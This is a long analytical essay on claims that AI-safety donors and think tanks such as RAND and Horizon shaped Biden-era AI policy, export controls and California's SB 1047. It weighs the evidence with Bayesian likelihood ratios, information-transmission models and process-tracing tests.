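Whether a statement is against interest depends on who the speaker expected to hear it. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner claimed that RAND "significantly influenced" the Biden administration's AI policy, citing Jason Matheny's weaker remark to RAND's staff that their analyses had "informed" export controls. Matheny was speaking to his own employees, so the remark was less clearly against his interest than if he had made it to a hostile reporter. Suppose he would have said it 80% of the time if the analyses had changed policy and 40% of the time if officials had merely read them. The ratio is 2, so an estimate of 20% that the analyses changed policy rises to 33%, less than half the figure for the chief of staff's admission.

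A leaked claim of influence may still be a boast, even if critics present it as an admission. RAND confirmed the private email in which Jeff Alstott described sharing his licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers, so he very probably wrote it. But the number is his own, and he was writing to a philanthropic network and may have wanted to appear well connected. Similarly, a critic can quote Andrea Miotti's statement to ControlAI's donors that its work "led to" parliamentary debates as a confession, but he was raising money and had a reason to emphasize the group's influence.

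Accusers also sometimes make claims against their own interest. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) concedes that two officials' ties to a think tank do not mean that the think tank or its donors dictated their views. Because this concession weakens the story, it is more credible than the headline. But such caveats also protect a newspaper from complaints, so the concession's likelihood ratio is probably well below 10.

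### Talk that costs nothing

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a speaker who knows some quantity and has a stake in how a listener acts on it. The speaker can say anything without penalty, and the listener cannot check what the speaker says. Crawford and Sobel showed that the speaker reveals only a range in which the quantity lies, never its exact value.

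*Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a simple model that fits a group reporting to a donor. The group's true influence is assumed to be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The donor wants to estimate it accurately, while the group wants the estimate to be too high by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the group can credibly send at most two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The donor guesses 0.15 after the first and 0.65 after the second. A group whose influence is exactly 0.3 would like the donor to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both guesses, so it gains nothing by sending the wrong message. If the donor believed more precise figures, groups would inflate them. A group that wants to exaggerate by 0.05 can credibly distinguish up to three ranges. If it wants to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the donor learns nothing from its message.

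Many speakers on AI policy want their audience to believe a claim regardless of the truth, rather than to overestimate by a fixed amount. A super PAC that warns of a takeover, for example, wants voters to believe in it no matter how little the donors achieved. Wolitzky notes that when the listener has a yes-or-no choice and the speaker always wants a yes, what the speaker says carries no information.

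A motivated claim can be more informative when it compares two things. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who gains equally from selling either. She has no reason to lie about which is better, and in his example, telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A donor might learn more by asking a group which of its two campaigns mattered more than by asking how much each one mattered, but only if the group has no favourite. Wolitzky doubts that results of this kind would hold if the seller had even a slight preference. Coefficient Giving named housing laws and no AI laws among its successes, at a time when claiming an AI law would have been politically risky, so its choice is weak evidence of which grants worked better.

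*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments in which speakers revealed less as their interests diverged from the listener's, as Crawford and Sobel's model implies, but consistently more than the model predicts. This is a reason to set the ratio for a motivated claim slightly above 1, but not much higher, since press officers have more practice at withholding information than laboratory volunteers do.

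### When rivals bring out the truth

A second family of models assumes that speakers can withhold facts but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever they present. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places talk with no penalty for lying at one end of a continuum and verifiable facts at the other. Claims about AI policy fall all along this continuum. Anyone can check a statement about a published grant, but hardly anyone can check one about a private meeting.

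In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied cases where the facts can be verified. They found that a shrewd and well-informed listener may not need to hear from rival speakers. Suppose a donor knows that a group wants to look influential and keeps proof of every edit a congressional office accepted. A group with three accepted edits will show all three, and a group with only one will still show it, because the donor would otherwise assume it had none. The donor can therefore safely conclude that a group that shows no edits had none accepted.

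A listener who lacks this knowledge is worse off. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to make up for that lack, although it helps when their interests are sufficiently opposed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates the most hopeful result, which is that the whole truth comes out if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

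AI policy falls short of these conditions in several ways. Many of the facts can't be checked. The public can't get congressional drafts through records requests, and even the executive branch keeps poor records on borrowed staff. Axios' *Scoop*, a report on Cruz's inquiry, quotes a 2022 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that the government's personnel office "does not have complete and accurate data" on such assignments and doesn't know how often agencies use them.

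Some claims may be true even though nobody wants to prove them. Suppose donors paid for dozens of fellows who changed almost nothing. Critics would lose their scandal if this came out. The safety groups would like reporters to believe it, but they probably wouldn't publish detailed evidence, because their donors would read it too.

Readers also often can't allow for speakers' interests because they don't know them. Donors can give through donor-advised funds, and influencers can hide that they are paid. The two sides' interests can also overlap. An industry group that wants to alarm voters and a safety group that wants to impress donors both gain if people think safety money is powerful, so their agreement is weak evidence that it is.

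Agreement between opposing sides is stronger evidence when the shared claim weakens one side's case. Politico reported that both supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy's network attributed its growth largely to Washington's shortage of staff with technical expertise. This explanation helps supporters by justifying the fellowships, but it weakens the critics' case because a programme that fills a shortage sounds less sinister than one that infiltrates Congress.

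Rivalry can even reduce what the public learns, if each side controls only the facts about itself. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two drug companies, each deciding whether to reveal how well its own drug works. Half the customers always buy the drug that looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work well. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of customers. If both reveal their results, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals alone gets 20% while its silent rival gets 40%, so both stay silent. If each company could also publish results about the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

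The comparison with lobbying is loose, because the companies in the model choose before they know the results, whereas lobbyists already know whom they have met. Still, safety groups and AI companies both hold private records of their contacts with Congress, and either side would give its opponents material if it published its records and the other did not. Each side can expose the other through records requests to federal agencies, which is closer to the second version of the drug example, but senators' offices are not subject to such requests.

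### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Historians and political scientists face the same problem when they rely on politicians' memories. Fairfield and Charman test their method on a 2005 reform in Chile that ended a tax subsidy for the wealthy. Fairfield had argued that the right-wing opposition gave way because its presidential candidate had complained about inequality and the president publicly challenged him to support the reform. A finance ministry official and the former president had both told her this.

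The story flattered the government, so both men had a reason to tell it even if it was false. Fairfield and Charman still gave it a ratio of 10 over each rival explanation, because they trusted the informants' knowledge and sincerity. This is generous for politicians describing their own success, and it is the same as the figure for the chief of staff's admission. A reader who has never met the informants might reasonably choose 2. The formula doesn't determine which figure is right, but it shows that the disagreement is about the informants' sincerity.

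Fairfield and Charman treat another piece of evidence more persuasively. Members of the governing coalition said they had considered ending the subsidy in several earlier reforms and had dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman gave this a ratio of 1,000 against the theory that Chile's consensual institutions produced the agreement, since the same institutions had failed to produce one before. They gave it a ratio of only 2 against the theory that the right's wealthy supporters had less at stake by 2005.

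They express these ratios in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 2 is about 3 decibels, a ratio of 10 is 10, and they would call evidence decisive at around 30. They cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that one decibel is about the smallest change in belief that people can reliably judge. The super PAC's statement has a ratio of 1.2, or about 0.8 decibels, which is slightly below that threshold.

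Fairfield and Charman largely accept the objection that all these numbers are guesses. They say that social science has no clear procedure for turning interviews and documents into probabilities, and that replacing vague words with numbers may only add false precision.

One reply is to report ranges. If the ratio for the super PAC's statement is between 1 and 1.5, an initial estimate of 20% becomes 20% to 27%. If the ratio for the admission is between 3 and 20, the same initial estimate becomes 43% to 83%. These ranges don't overlap, so a reader can reject both of the original guesses and still conclude that the admission matters much more. Fairfield and Charman warn that a range only "relocates the arbitrariness", because somebody still has to choose its endpoints. They prefer to repeat the calculation with different inputs to see how extreme a sceptic's assumptions must be to overturn the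 result.

This works best when the evidence mostly points one way. They caution that when it is mixed, small changes in the guesses may reverse the conclusion. The method also takes a lot of work. Their analysis of the Chilean case was longer than the article it came from, which also covered three other cases. They recommend the method mainly for training judgment and for finding out exactly where two scholars disagree. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply to other critics of the method, takes a more optimistic view of what it can add to qualitative research. Evaluators use it too. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2016), in *Process Tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, apply it to claims that a programme contributed to an outcome, the kind of claim safety groups make to donors.

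### Counting a repeated report once

Suppose a newspaper's investigation has a likelihood ratio of 2, and four other outlets repeat it. A reader who starts at 20% and counts the investigation once moves to 33%, but one who treats all five reports as independent doubles the odds five times, multiplying them by 32, and moves to 89%.

The second reader is right if the other outlets only copied the original report. The ratio for a later report is the probability that it would appear, given the original, if the claim was true, divided by the same probability if the claim was false. A newsletter that summarises every big story would have run this one in either case, so its ratio is 1. If each of the four outlets did a little checking of its own, with a ratio of 1.1, the estimate would rise to 42%.

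Different kinds of sources can still depend on each other. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who tells a researcher the same story that a newspaper printed seven months earlier. The informant may have read it there. Similarly, a congressional aide who tells a reporter in 2026 that everyone knows Horizon's fellows write bills may be repeating what they remember from a 2023 article.

### From Politico to the Senate and back to the press

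Much of the later coverage of Horizon is based on Politico's article of October 13, 2023. Four days later, Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) retold it for a Fortune newsletter. The Daily Caller News Foundation, The New American and Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) also published versions. All four credited Politico but changed the story.

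Lazzaro wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence and that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". Politico had written only that fellows "appear to" have direct roles in writing bills, and it had found many of their names on Horizon's public website. The New American reported a $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety as $5.2 billion, and the Daily Caller News Foundation gave a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company as $50. All four left out a reply that Politico had included, in which Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy. That reply was some of the best evidence against the charge.

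Copied mistakes can help trace a story to its source. Politico wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill, although the act does not cover members' personal offices. Lazzaro repeated this almost word for word, and the Washington Examiner made the same mistake in November 2025. Two reporters could misread a statute independently, but there are other signs that the Examiner's article derives from Politico's. Its description of Matheny as a "luminary" of effective altruism matches Politico's text, as does part of Horizon's defence. It also quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight on the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", without saying when he made the remark. He had made it to Politico two years earlier, so a reader could easily mistake it for a judgment on the programme as it stood in 2025.

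Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the story on July 1, 2024, in letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation. In the letter to the science foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), he asked how agencies had met the early deadlines in President Biden's AI order after hiring only 150 people for AI work. He listed four possibilities: hiring more staff, pausing other projects, giving existing staff more duties, or borrowing AI fellows from outside organisations.

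The committee's press release, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding*, quotes this sentence but replaces the first three possibilities with an ellipsis, so it reads that agencies "would have had to . . . bring on AI fellows". Axios printed the same shortened quotation, so its readers saw one of Cruz's guesses presented as the only explanation.

Cruz also wrote that critics had "reasonable concerns" that AI fellows were shaping policy for their organisations' funders. His footnote cites only Politico's October 2023 article. For the claim that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce Departments, he cites a March 2024 New York Post article whose headline described effective altruists "secretly" placing followers in the White House. He adds Politico's earlier reporting on Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and concludes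 that "large AI technology companies" were influencing the administration from the inside. The press release called the money "Big Tech" funding. But his examples of people who funded government posts are two wealthy individuals, and he names no company that did so.

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner quoted the sentence about "reasonable concerns" as Cruz's own argument and did not mention Politico. This gave a senator's authority to worries that a few people had expressed in interviews with Politico two and a half years earlier.

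Several of these publications did add evidence, and a reader should count it. Leaving out whatever they took from Politico gives the following list:

| Publication | New material | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Caller News Foundation | The donors' gifts to Democrats | Their politics |
| Lazzaro | None | |
| The New American | None, apart from the error | |
| Naked Capitalism | An unnamed insider's theory that AI investors want rules to keep out small rivals | Motive |
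| New York Post, as Cruz cites it | Fellows at the National Security Council and the Commerce Department | Placement |
| Cruz's letter | The science foundation's request for money to support 1,630 Personnel Act positions | How common such posts are |
| Washington Examiner, 2025 | Profiles of fellows who worked on export controls; placements by party | Placement and subject of work |
| Washington Examiner, 2026 | Federal records on the hiring of a White House AI adviser | Placement and pay |

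The 1,630 positions somewhat weaken Cruz's suspicion. There are many times more of them than fellows Horizon has ever placed, so a Personnel Act post is not in itself a sign of AI donors' influence. Cruz was right that the foundation's budget request didn't show where these people came from. The names, duties and copies of written agreements he asked for would be better evidence than anything he cited.

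Counting Politico, nine publications repeated or extended the charge. If a reader gave each a ratio of 2, an estimate of 20% that the network had changed some AI policy would rise to 99%. It would rise to 46% if the reader gave Politico 2, the Post and the two Examiner articles 1.2 each for their new evidence, and the rest 1. These ratios are also invented, and the records from 2026 may deserve more than 1.2 because they concern a senior official who worked on an identifiable policy.

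Favourable claims about safety groups spread the same way. Founders Pledge and Horizon's job-board text both give a 100% retention figure, but it probably came from Horizon in both cases, so it should count as one piece of evidence. A donor who has already read ControlAI's impact report should count only what the outside analysis added, such as the comparison with other British campaigns.

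## Testing the claims about Biden's AI order and chip export controls

The best-supported capture claim concerns Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order gave federal agencies many tasks on AI and made companies report on their most powerful models. Critics say that the RAND Corporation, which was receiving millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, helped write the order's section on safety and security. Unlike the licensing plan that Horizon fellows supposedly advanced in Congress, the order took effect. Six weeks before the signing, a senior RAND researcher had given the Senate a list of what he wanted, so anyone can compare that list with the order.

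### Four tests for a claim about causes

Political scientists who study single decisions often use process tracing, a method of looking for evidence that separates one explanation of an event from its rivals. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts such evidence into four tests, according to whether a claim must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it. Suppose the claim is that an adviser wrote a particular clause in an order:

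- In a hoop test, failure eliminates the claim but success doesn't confirm it. If the adviser had no contact with the drafters before the clause appeared, the claim is dead. If they did meet, it survives, and so do most of its rivals.
- A smoking gun confirms the claim, but its absence only weakens it. An example is an email in which the adviser sends the clause to a drafter who had nothing like it.
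- A straw in the wind shifts the balance slightly. The adviser may have favoured the clause for years, but so may other people.
- A doubly decisive test settles the matter either way. A complete, dated set of drafts and letters would show whether the clause came from the adviser.

These labels are rough versions of likelihood ratios, since the framework draws informally on Bayesian logic, as *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) notes. Collier warns against applying them rigidly. The same document can be a straw in the wind for one wording of a claim and a smoking gun for a more modest wording. Doubly decisive evidence is rarely available, according to the evaluators' reference site BetterEvaluation, and nobody has published any about RAND.

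### What RAND gave the White House

RAND admits that it contributed to the order, and the dispute is about how much. The Washington Examiner quoted Jason Matheny telling RAND's staff, days before the signing, that their analyses had informed export controls and a coming executive action. His remark is only weak evidence that RAND wrote any of the order.

Politico published a fuller account in December 2023, which Senator Ted Cruz summarised in a letter to Matheny dated September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico reported that RAND senior information scientist Jeff Alstott and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked especially on section 4, which covers safety and security. A RAND spokesperson told Politico that the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

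In September 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* quoted a RAND spokesperson as saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting Biden's AI order, but that researchers had supplied technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it.

The RAND spokesperson's concession to Politico is the closest thing to conclusive evidence, though only for a modest claim. It is more credible because RAND was trying to minimize its role. The drafts could support the stronger claim that the White House adopted RAND's wording, but someone would have to compare them with the order, which can't be done from a newspaper's description. The two accounts may not conflict, since recommending a provision can include supplying its text.

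VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* reports that Sella Nevo, who directs one of RAND's many research groups, a centre on biological threats and emerging technologies, said neither he nor his centre was directly involved in the order or aware of it. He also said that providing research and analysis to policymakers is "literally what we do". That is a reasonable defence of the work as proper, but he was also acknowledging that RAND tries to influence policy.

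Cruz went further than the evidence. He wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped to draft the order, but Matheny was speaking at a staff meeting, and the remarks the Examiner quotes are about analyses that informed the order. Cruz described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies, although Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of its money. He put its 2023 gift to RAND at $16 million but didn't show that the gift paid for any work on the order. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* also said that RAND had "heavily shaped" the order. It cited Politico on RAND's ties to the AI safety movement but added no evidence about the drafting.

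Cruz made one strong claim that readers can test. He wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" that a senior RAND official had given Congress. In a footnote, he invites readers to compare the testimony with the order, but he doesn't list the matching sections.

### The six recommendations beside the order

The official was Alstott, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023. His written statement, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), includes a note that the opinions are his own and not RAND's. The text of the order is in the Federal Register (*Executive Order 14110*, 2023).

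In the comparison below, a match is close if section 4 imposes the main measure Alstott recommended, loose if the section addresses the same subject with a weaker or narrower measure, and absent if nothing in the section serves the same purpose.

| Alstott's recommendation | What section 4 does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners report large computing clusters, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Makes owners report large clusters; orders rules for identifying foreign cloud customers only | Close |
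| Make developers of powerful models protect them from theft | Makes developers report what protection they have | Loose |
| Put powerful models through independent assessment, and hold back unsafe ones | Makes developers report the results of their own safety tests | Loose |
| Create a safe harbour where companies and government can share safety problems | Nothing | Absent |
| Make sellers of gene synthesis services and devices check their customers | Encourages providers to screen customers, under a new framework | Loose |
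| Make providers screen synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | Encourages screening, and makes recipients of federal life-science grants buy from providers that follow the framework | Loose |

One of the six has a close match in the order, four have loose matches and one has none. A more generous grader could call the last row close, because Alstott also asked the government to support a universal screening system and the order told several agencies to work on standards, databases and stress tests for one. A stricter grader could rate the first row lower, since the order doesn't make cluster owners improve their security. But "captures all six" is wrong on any fair reading. Cruz could accurately have written that section 4 addresses five of the six subjects.

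Of the loose matches, independent assessment is the loosest. Alstott compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches. He wanted risk assessments before training, tests at intervals during training and a safety review before release, and a model that failed could be stopped. Under the order, companies ran the tests themselves and reported the results to the government. The order gave nobody the power to stop a model, but it asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating models that might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

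Alstott suggested that the security rules could start with models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, which was also the order's interim threshold for reporting on models. The thresholds for clusters differed. Alstott's example was 10,000 advanced chips, while the order used a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. That capacity equals 100,000 chips if each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what the best ones managed in 2023 at a precision commonly used for training. Alstott's rule would therefore have covered many more clusters. Running at full speed, 100,000 of these chips would need about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 10,000 would need nearly four months.

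The order also has a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Neither this threshold nor the order's central term, "dual-use foundation model", appears in Alstott's testimony. The order omits his suggestion of screening genetic fragments longer than 50 base pairs.

### How a match can arise without influence

The comparison is a hoop test. If Alstott and his colleagues helped draft section 4, it should contain some of what he wanted, and it does. The claim would be hard to believe if section 4 contained none of it. But the two would also match if Alstott and the White House had drawn on the same earlier work.

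The provision on cloud customers clearly had an earlier government source. It extends a national emergency over foreign hacking and builds on an order that President Trump issued on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office, to address foreign hackers' use of American cloud computing. Biden's order added reports on foreigners who train large AI models, but it followed an existing approach. This is strong evidence that at least this provision originated inside the government.

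The order's section on gene synthesis also drew on earlier government work, because it directs officials to incorporate existing federal guidance. Nevo pointed out that the voluntary commitments AI companies gave the White House in July 2023 already covered the protection of models. Nevo works for RAND and had reason to play down its role, but the commitments are public and easy to check.

Senators had also heard similar ideas. In the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), the transcript of the hearing at which Alstott spoke, Senator Mitt Romney mentions several proposals before any witness testifies. They include testing new models before release, delaying a launch until the developer fixes any flaws, and tracking powerful chips. Sam Altman's call for licensing was also circulating.

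Some of these apparently separate sources may lead back to RAND. Alstott's testimony builds on Matheny's earlier statements to Congress, and Matheny had warned a House committee about AI and synthetic biology that February (RAND, 2023). If officials had RAND's advice in mind when they negotiated the July commitments, RAND was part of the shared source. Another witness at the September hearing, Dewey Murdick, endorsed DNA screening, but he was responding to what he had just heard. He also ran CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded.

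Alstott may also have known what the draft order contained. He had worked on technology at the White House science office and the National Security Council, and at the time of the hearing he was both a RAND employee and an expert for the National Science Foundation. If Politico was right about the written drafts, he had seen at least some of the text. Suppose that officials listed ten measures in June and sent them to RAND in July, and that RAND liked six and suggested no changes. If its researcher then recommended those six to the Senate in September, his recommendations would match the order perfectly even though RAND had changed nothing in it.

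The hearing itself is unlikely to have shaped the order. Biden signed it 41 days later, and it fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, so officials had probably written much of it before the hearing. The testimony is more useful as a record of what Alstott may have been telling officials in private.

The shared figure of 10²⁶ is the most suggestive detail, but it could be a coincidence. Alstott described a model of that size as several times larger than any yet made, so a drafter who wanted a round number just above every existing model could have chosen the same power of ten without his help. The shared figure is therefore weak evidence of influence, though stronger than a shared worry about biological weapons. Fox News presented the order's statement that realising AI's benefits "requires mitigating its substantial risks" as a sign of effective altruist thinking, but this is almost no evidence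 because nearly any government could have written that sentence.

The missing recommendations count against the strongest version of the claim. If RAND had controlled section 4, we would expect it to include independent assessments and a power to hold back dangerous models, the most forceful of Alstott's measures. The claim fails that hoop test, but the result isn't quite conclusive, because a president can't create a licensing system without authority from Congress. White House lawyers might have removed such a power even if everyone there agreed with RAND.

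Rival explanations don't always exclude one another, as Collier points out in a 2019 addendum to his article. Officials may have decided for themselves to act on model security and gene synthesis, then used RAND's expertise to turn those decisions into provisions. This fits both RAND's statement that policymakers asked for its help and the mixture of close and loose matches. If so, RAND would have affected the details of section 4, and perhaps how quickly officials finished it, more than the choice of subjects.

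RAND's help mattered more if few others could have given it. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official who testified beside Alstott, told the senators that the government had a "dramatic shortage of AI talent". If he was right, the White House might have struggled to replace RAND.

Cruz asked for some of the records that could narrow this down. Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* lists his requests, which covered every meeting between RAND and federal employees from June 1 to November 1, 2023, and all documents RAND had given the government since Biden took office. RAND's files might contain a smoking gun, such as a provision it sent before the White House had one. A doubly decisive test would also need the White House's earlier drafts, because RAND's files can't show what officials had already written.

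### The rest of the order, and its revocation

RAND's subjects took up a small part of the order. *By the Numbers* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts 150 requirements in the order, spread across more than 50 federal bodies. Of these, 23 (15%) are in the group that covers safety standards, critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Even that group is broader than Alstott's list, which did not include banks' cybersecurity or the protection of power and water systems. Another 21 requirements are about hiring AI experts into government. Much of the rest concerns civil rights, consumer protection, immigration and the government's own use of AI.

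Counting requirements understates the importance of section 4, however. Stanford HAI cautions that the requirements differ greatly in scale. Most gave agencies work to do, whereas the reporting rules applied to private companies. By late January 2024, developers of the most powerful systems had to send their safety test results to the Department of Commerce, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024). RAND probably contributed to these reporting rules, the part of Biden's AI order that AI companies noticed most, but it would be wrong to say that RAND wrote the order.

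President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued, according to a note in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Days later he told his advisers to review every policy, rule and other agency action taken under it, according to the Federal Register (2025). Agencies may have kept some of what they built, and companies may have kept testing practices they adopted because of the order. But a claim of lasting influence needs evidence that a particular measure survived the review.

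Similar ideas returned in 2026. Fortune's *Trump’s AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (2026) reported in May that the president was considering an order to set up a working group of officials and industry. One option was a formal government review of new models, and officials were looking at a process under development in Britain, according to an account that Platformer quoted. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reported that David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg then lobbied Trump not to sign.

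This may have happened because governments tend to consider testing and reporting rules once AI systems become powerful enough to worry them, whoever advises them. That explanation fits at least as well as the delayed influence that an admirer of RAND could claim. If an administration hostile to the AI safety community could come close to such an order, Biden's might have adopted something similar without RAND.

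### Ben Buchanan and the chip export controls

Matheny also mentioned export controls in his remark to his staff. The Biden administration began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and critics suspect the same donors were behind that policy. Their evidence centres on Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University academic who became one of Biden's main AI advisers. Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the controls.

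In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published details from personnel documents obtained through a records request. Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. During that time he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Buchanan, who directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, and assigned him to help craft the administration's AI policies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

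Taxpayers funded Buchanan's White House position. The White House recruited him from CSET, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the centre's funding. The documents do not show that CSET's donors paid for his government work.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had worked his entire career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI and to make the technology safe. He said he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Like most denials, this is very weak evidence. Matheny was one of those senior staff, so the reply doesn't address the suspicion that ties to CSET affected the policy. Buchanan also said that both Biden and Trump had used the Personnel Act to hire AI experts, which is easier to check and makes the arrangement look more ordinary.

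Buchanan very probably influenced the controls. The claim passes a hoop test, because he worked in the White House and AI policy was his job. Semafor's description is fairly strong straw-in-the-wind evidence, though it would count for more if the Examiner had also reported what Semafor based it on.

The other claim, that donors influenced the controls through Matheny, has much less support. The best evidence for it is a 2017 speech in which, according to Fox News, he told effective altruists that there was "low-hanging fruit within government positions" and that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. Four years later he was in the White House and hired a colleague from a centre that effective altruist donors had funded. The speech is direct evidence of what Matheny wanted, but weak evidence of why he made this appointment. He might have chosen a former colleague whose work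 he knew simply because he needed an expert on AI and security.

The Examiner also points to Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic, which wrote to the Trump administration in 2025 in support of the controls. This, too, is only weak evidence for the claim, because the letter came several years after Buchanan's appointment and Anthropic was a new company when he joined the government.

National security policy is a strong rival explanation. Matheny had been a senior intelligence official, and Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, according to a biography from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that does research for the intelligence agencies. CSET opened the following year, so his standing on AI and security did not depend on it. His security work is harder to separate from his beliefs, because he was already speaking to effective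 altruists by 2017.

If security concerns explain the controls, people without ties to AI safety donors should also have wanted them. The explanation easily passes this test, though passing does not prove it. In November 2025 the Examiner acknowledged that national security hawks favour limiting China's access to chips, and that autumn the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its defence bill. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* credits the first Trump administration with starting national AI policy and the discussions that led to the CHIPS Act, but this is weaker evidence because subsidies for American factories are a different policy from export limits.

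The controls have also survived only in part. According to the Examiner, the Trump administration rescinded the rule restricting chip exports. But the Biden administration issued more than one such rule, and the article doesn't identify which one was rescinded, so it doesn't show how much of Buchanan's work remains.

Older documents could show whether the donors' influence or security concerns better explain the export controls. If officials had proposed similar controls before Matheny and Buchanan arrived in 2021, or if Buchanan had argued for them before he worked at CSET, the donors' money would have made less difference. If the idea first appeared in CSET's research and Buchanan then put it in White House memos, the case for the centre's influence would be strong. Even so, the donors could have funded people who already agreed with them, as the Examiner concedes they often do. Their money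 would then have paid for more staff and helped those people's existing views get more attention.

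## Laws with several claimants: California, New York and the European Union

Officials drafted Biden's AI order in private, so few outsiders could credibly claim to have shaped it. A bill passes through committees and public amendments, so many more people can claim a part in it. The governor of California, a state senator, three campaign groups and the AI company Anthropic have all taken some credit for SB 53, the state's 2025 AI safety law. Most of what they say is accurate, but it doesn't show how much difference any one of them made.

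### Why shares of credit need not add up to 100%

When three groups campaign for a bill, it may need all of them to pass, or only one. The table below shows three possibilities for a bill that passed but would have failed if all three groups had stayed away. A group gets 100% if the bill would have failed had only that group stayed away, and 0% if it would still have passed. If any one group was enough, each gets 0%, even though the bill would have failed with none of them.

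| What the bill needed | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 100% | 100% | 100% | 300% |
| Any one group | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Group A, and either B or C | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The total in the last row is 100% only by coincidence. B and C each seem useless, but the bill would have failed if both had stayed away. If one donor funded both groups, that donor had full influence, even though neither group had any individually. A few donors fund much of the AI safety community, so an evaluator who checks their grants one at a time could wrongly conclude that the money changed nothing.

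Economists can make the shares of credit add up to 100% with the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Each group's share is the fraction of all possible joining orders in which its arrival makes the bill pass. When the bill needs A and either B or C, A's arrival is decisive in four of the six orders, and B's and C's in one each. A therefore gets 67% of the credit and the others about 17% each. This is a reasonable way to share a prize, but a donor deciding whether to fund B can't tell from the 17% what would happen without B.

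Most laws are messier than these examples because different people push different clauses in different directions. It is often easier to find out who changed a clause than who caused the law.

### SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The bill covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to adopt safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

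In California, a bill's author is a legislator, while its sponsor is an outside organisation that backs it and often helps write it. The state disclosed the safety groups' role in an official analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, which names three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

Critics in the technology industry nevertheless treated it as a revelation. Fortune (2024) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, responded to a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism by writing "EA just doing EA things". The article noted that Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, the sponsor's sister organisation.

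Sympathetic insiders describe the sponsors' role in much the same way. Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with effective altruists, credits the three co-sponsors with much of the bill's detail and support. *AISN #45*, the Center for AI Safety's review of its own year, mentions co-sponsoring the bill. Critics and insiders both gain from making the sponsors look important, but the committee's analysis supports their account.

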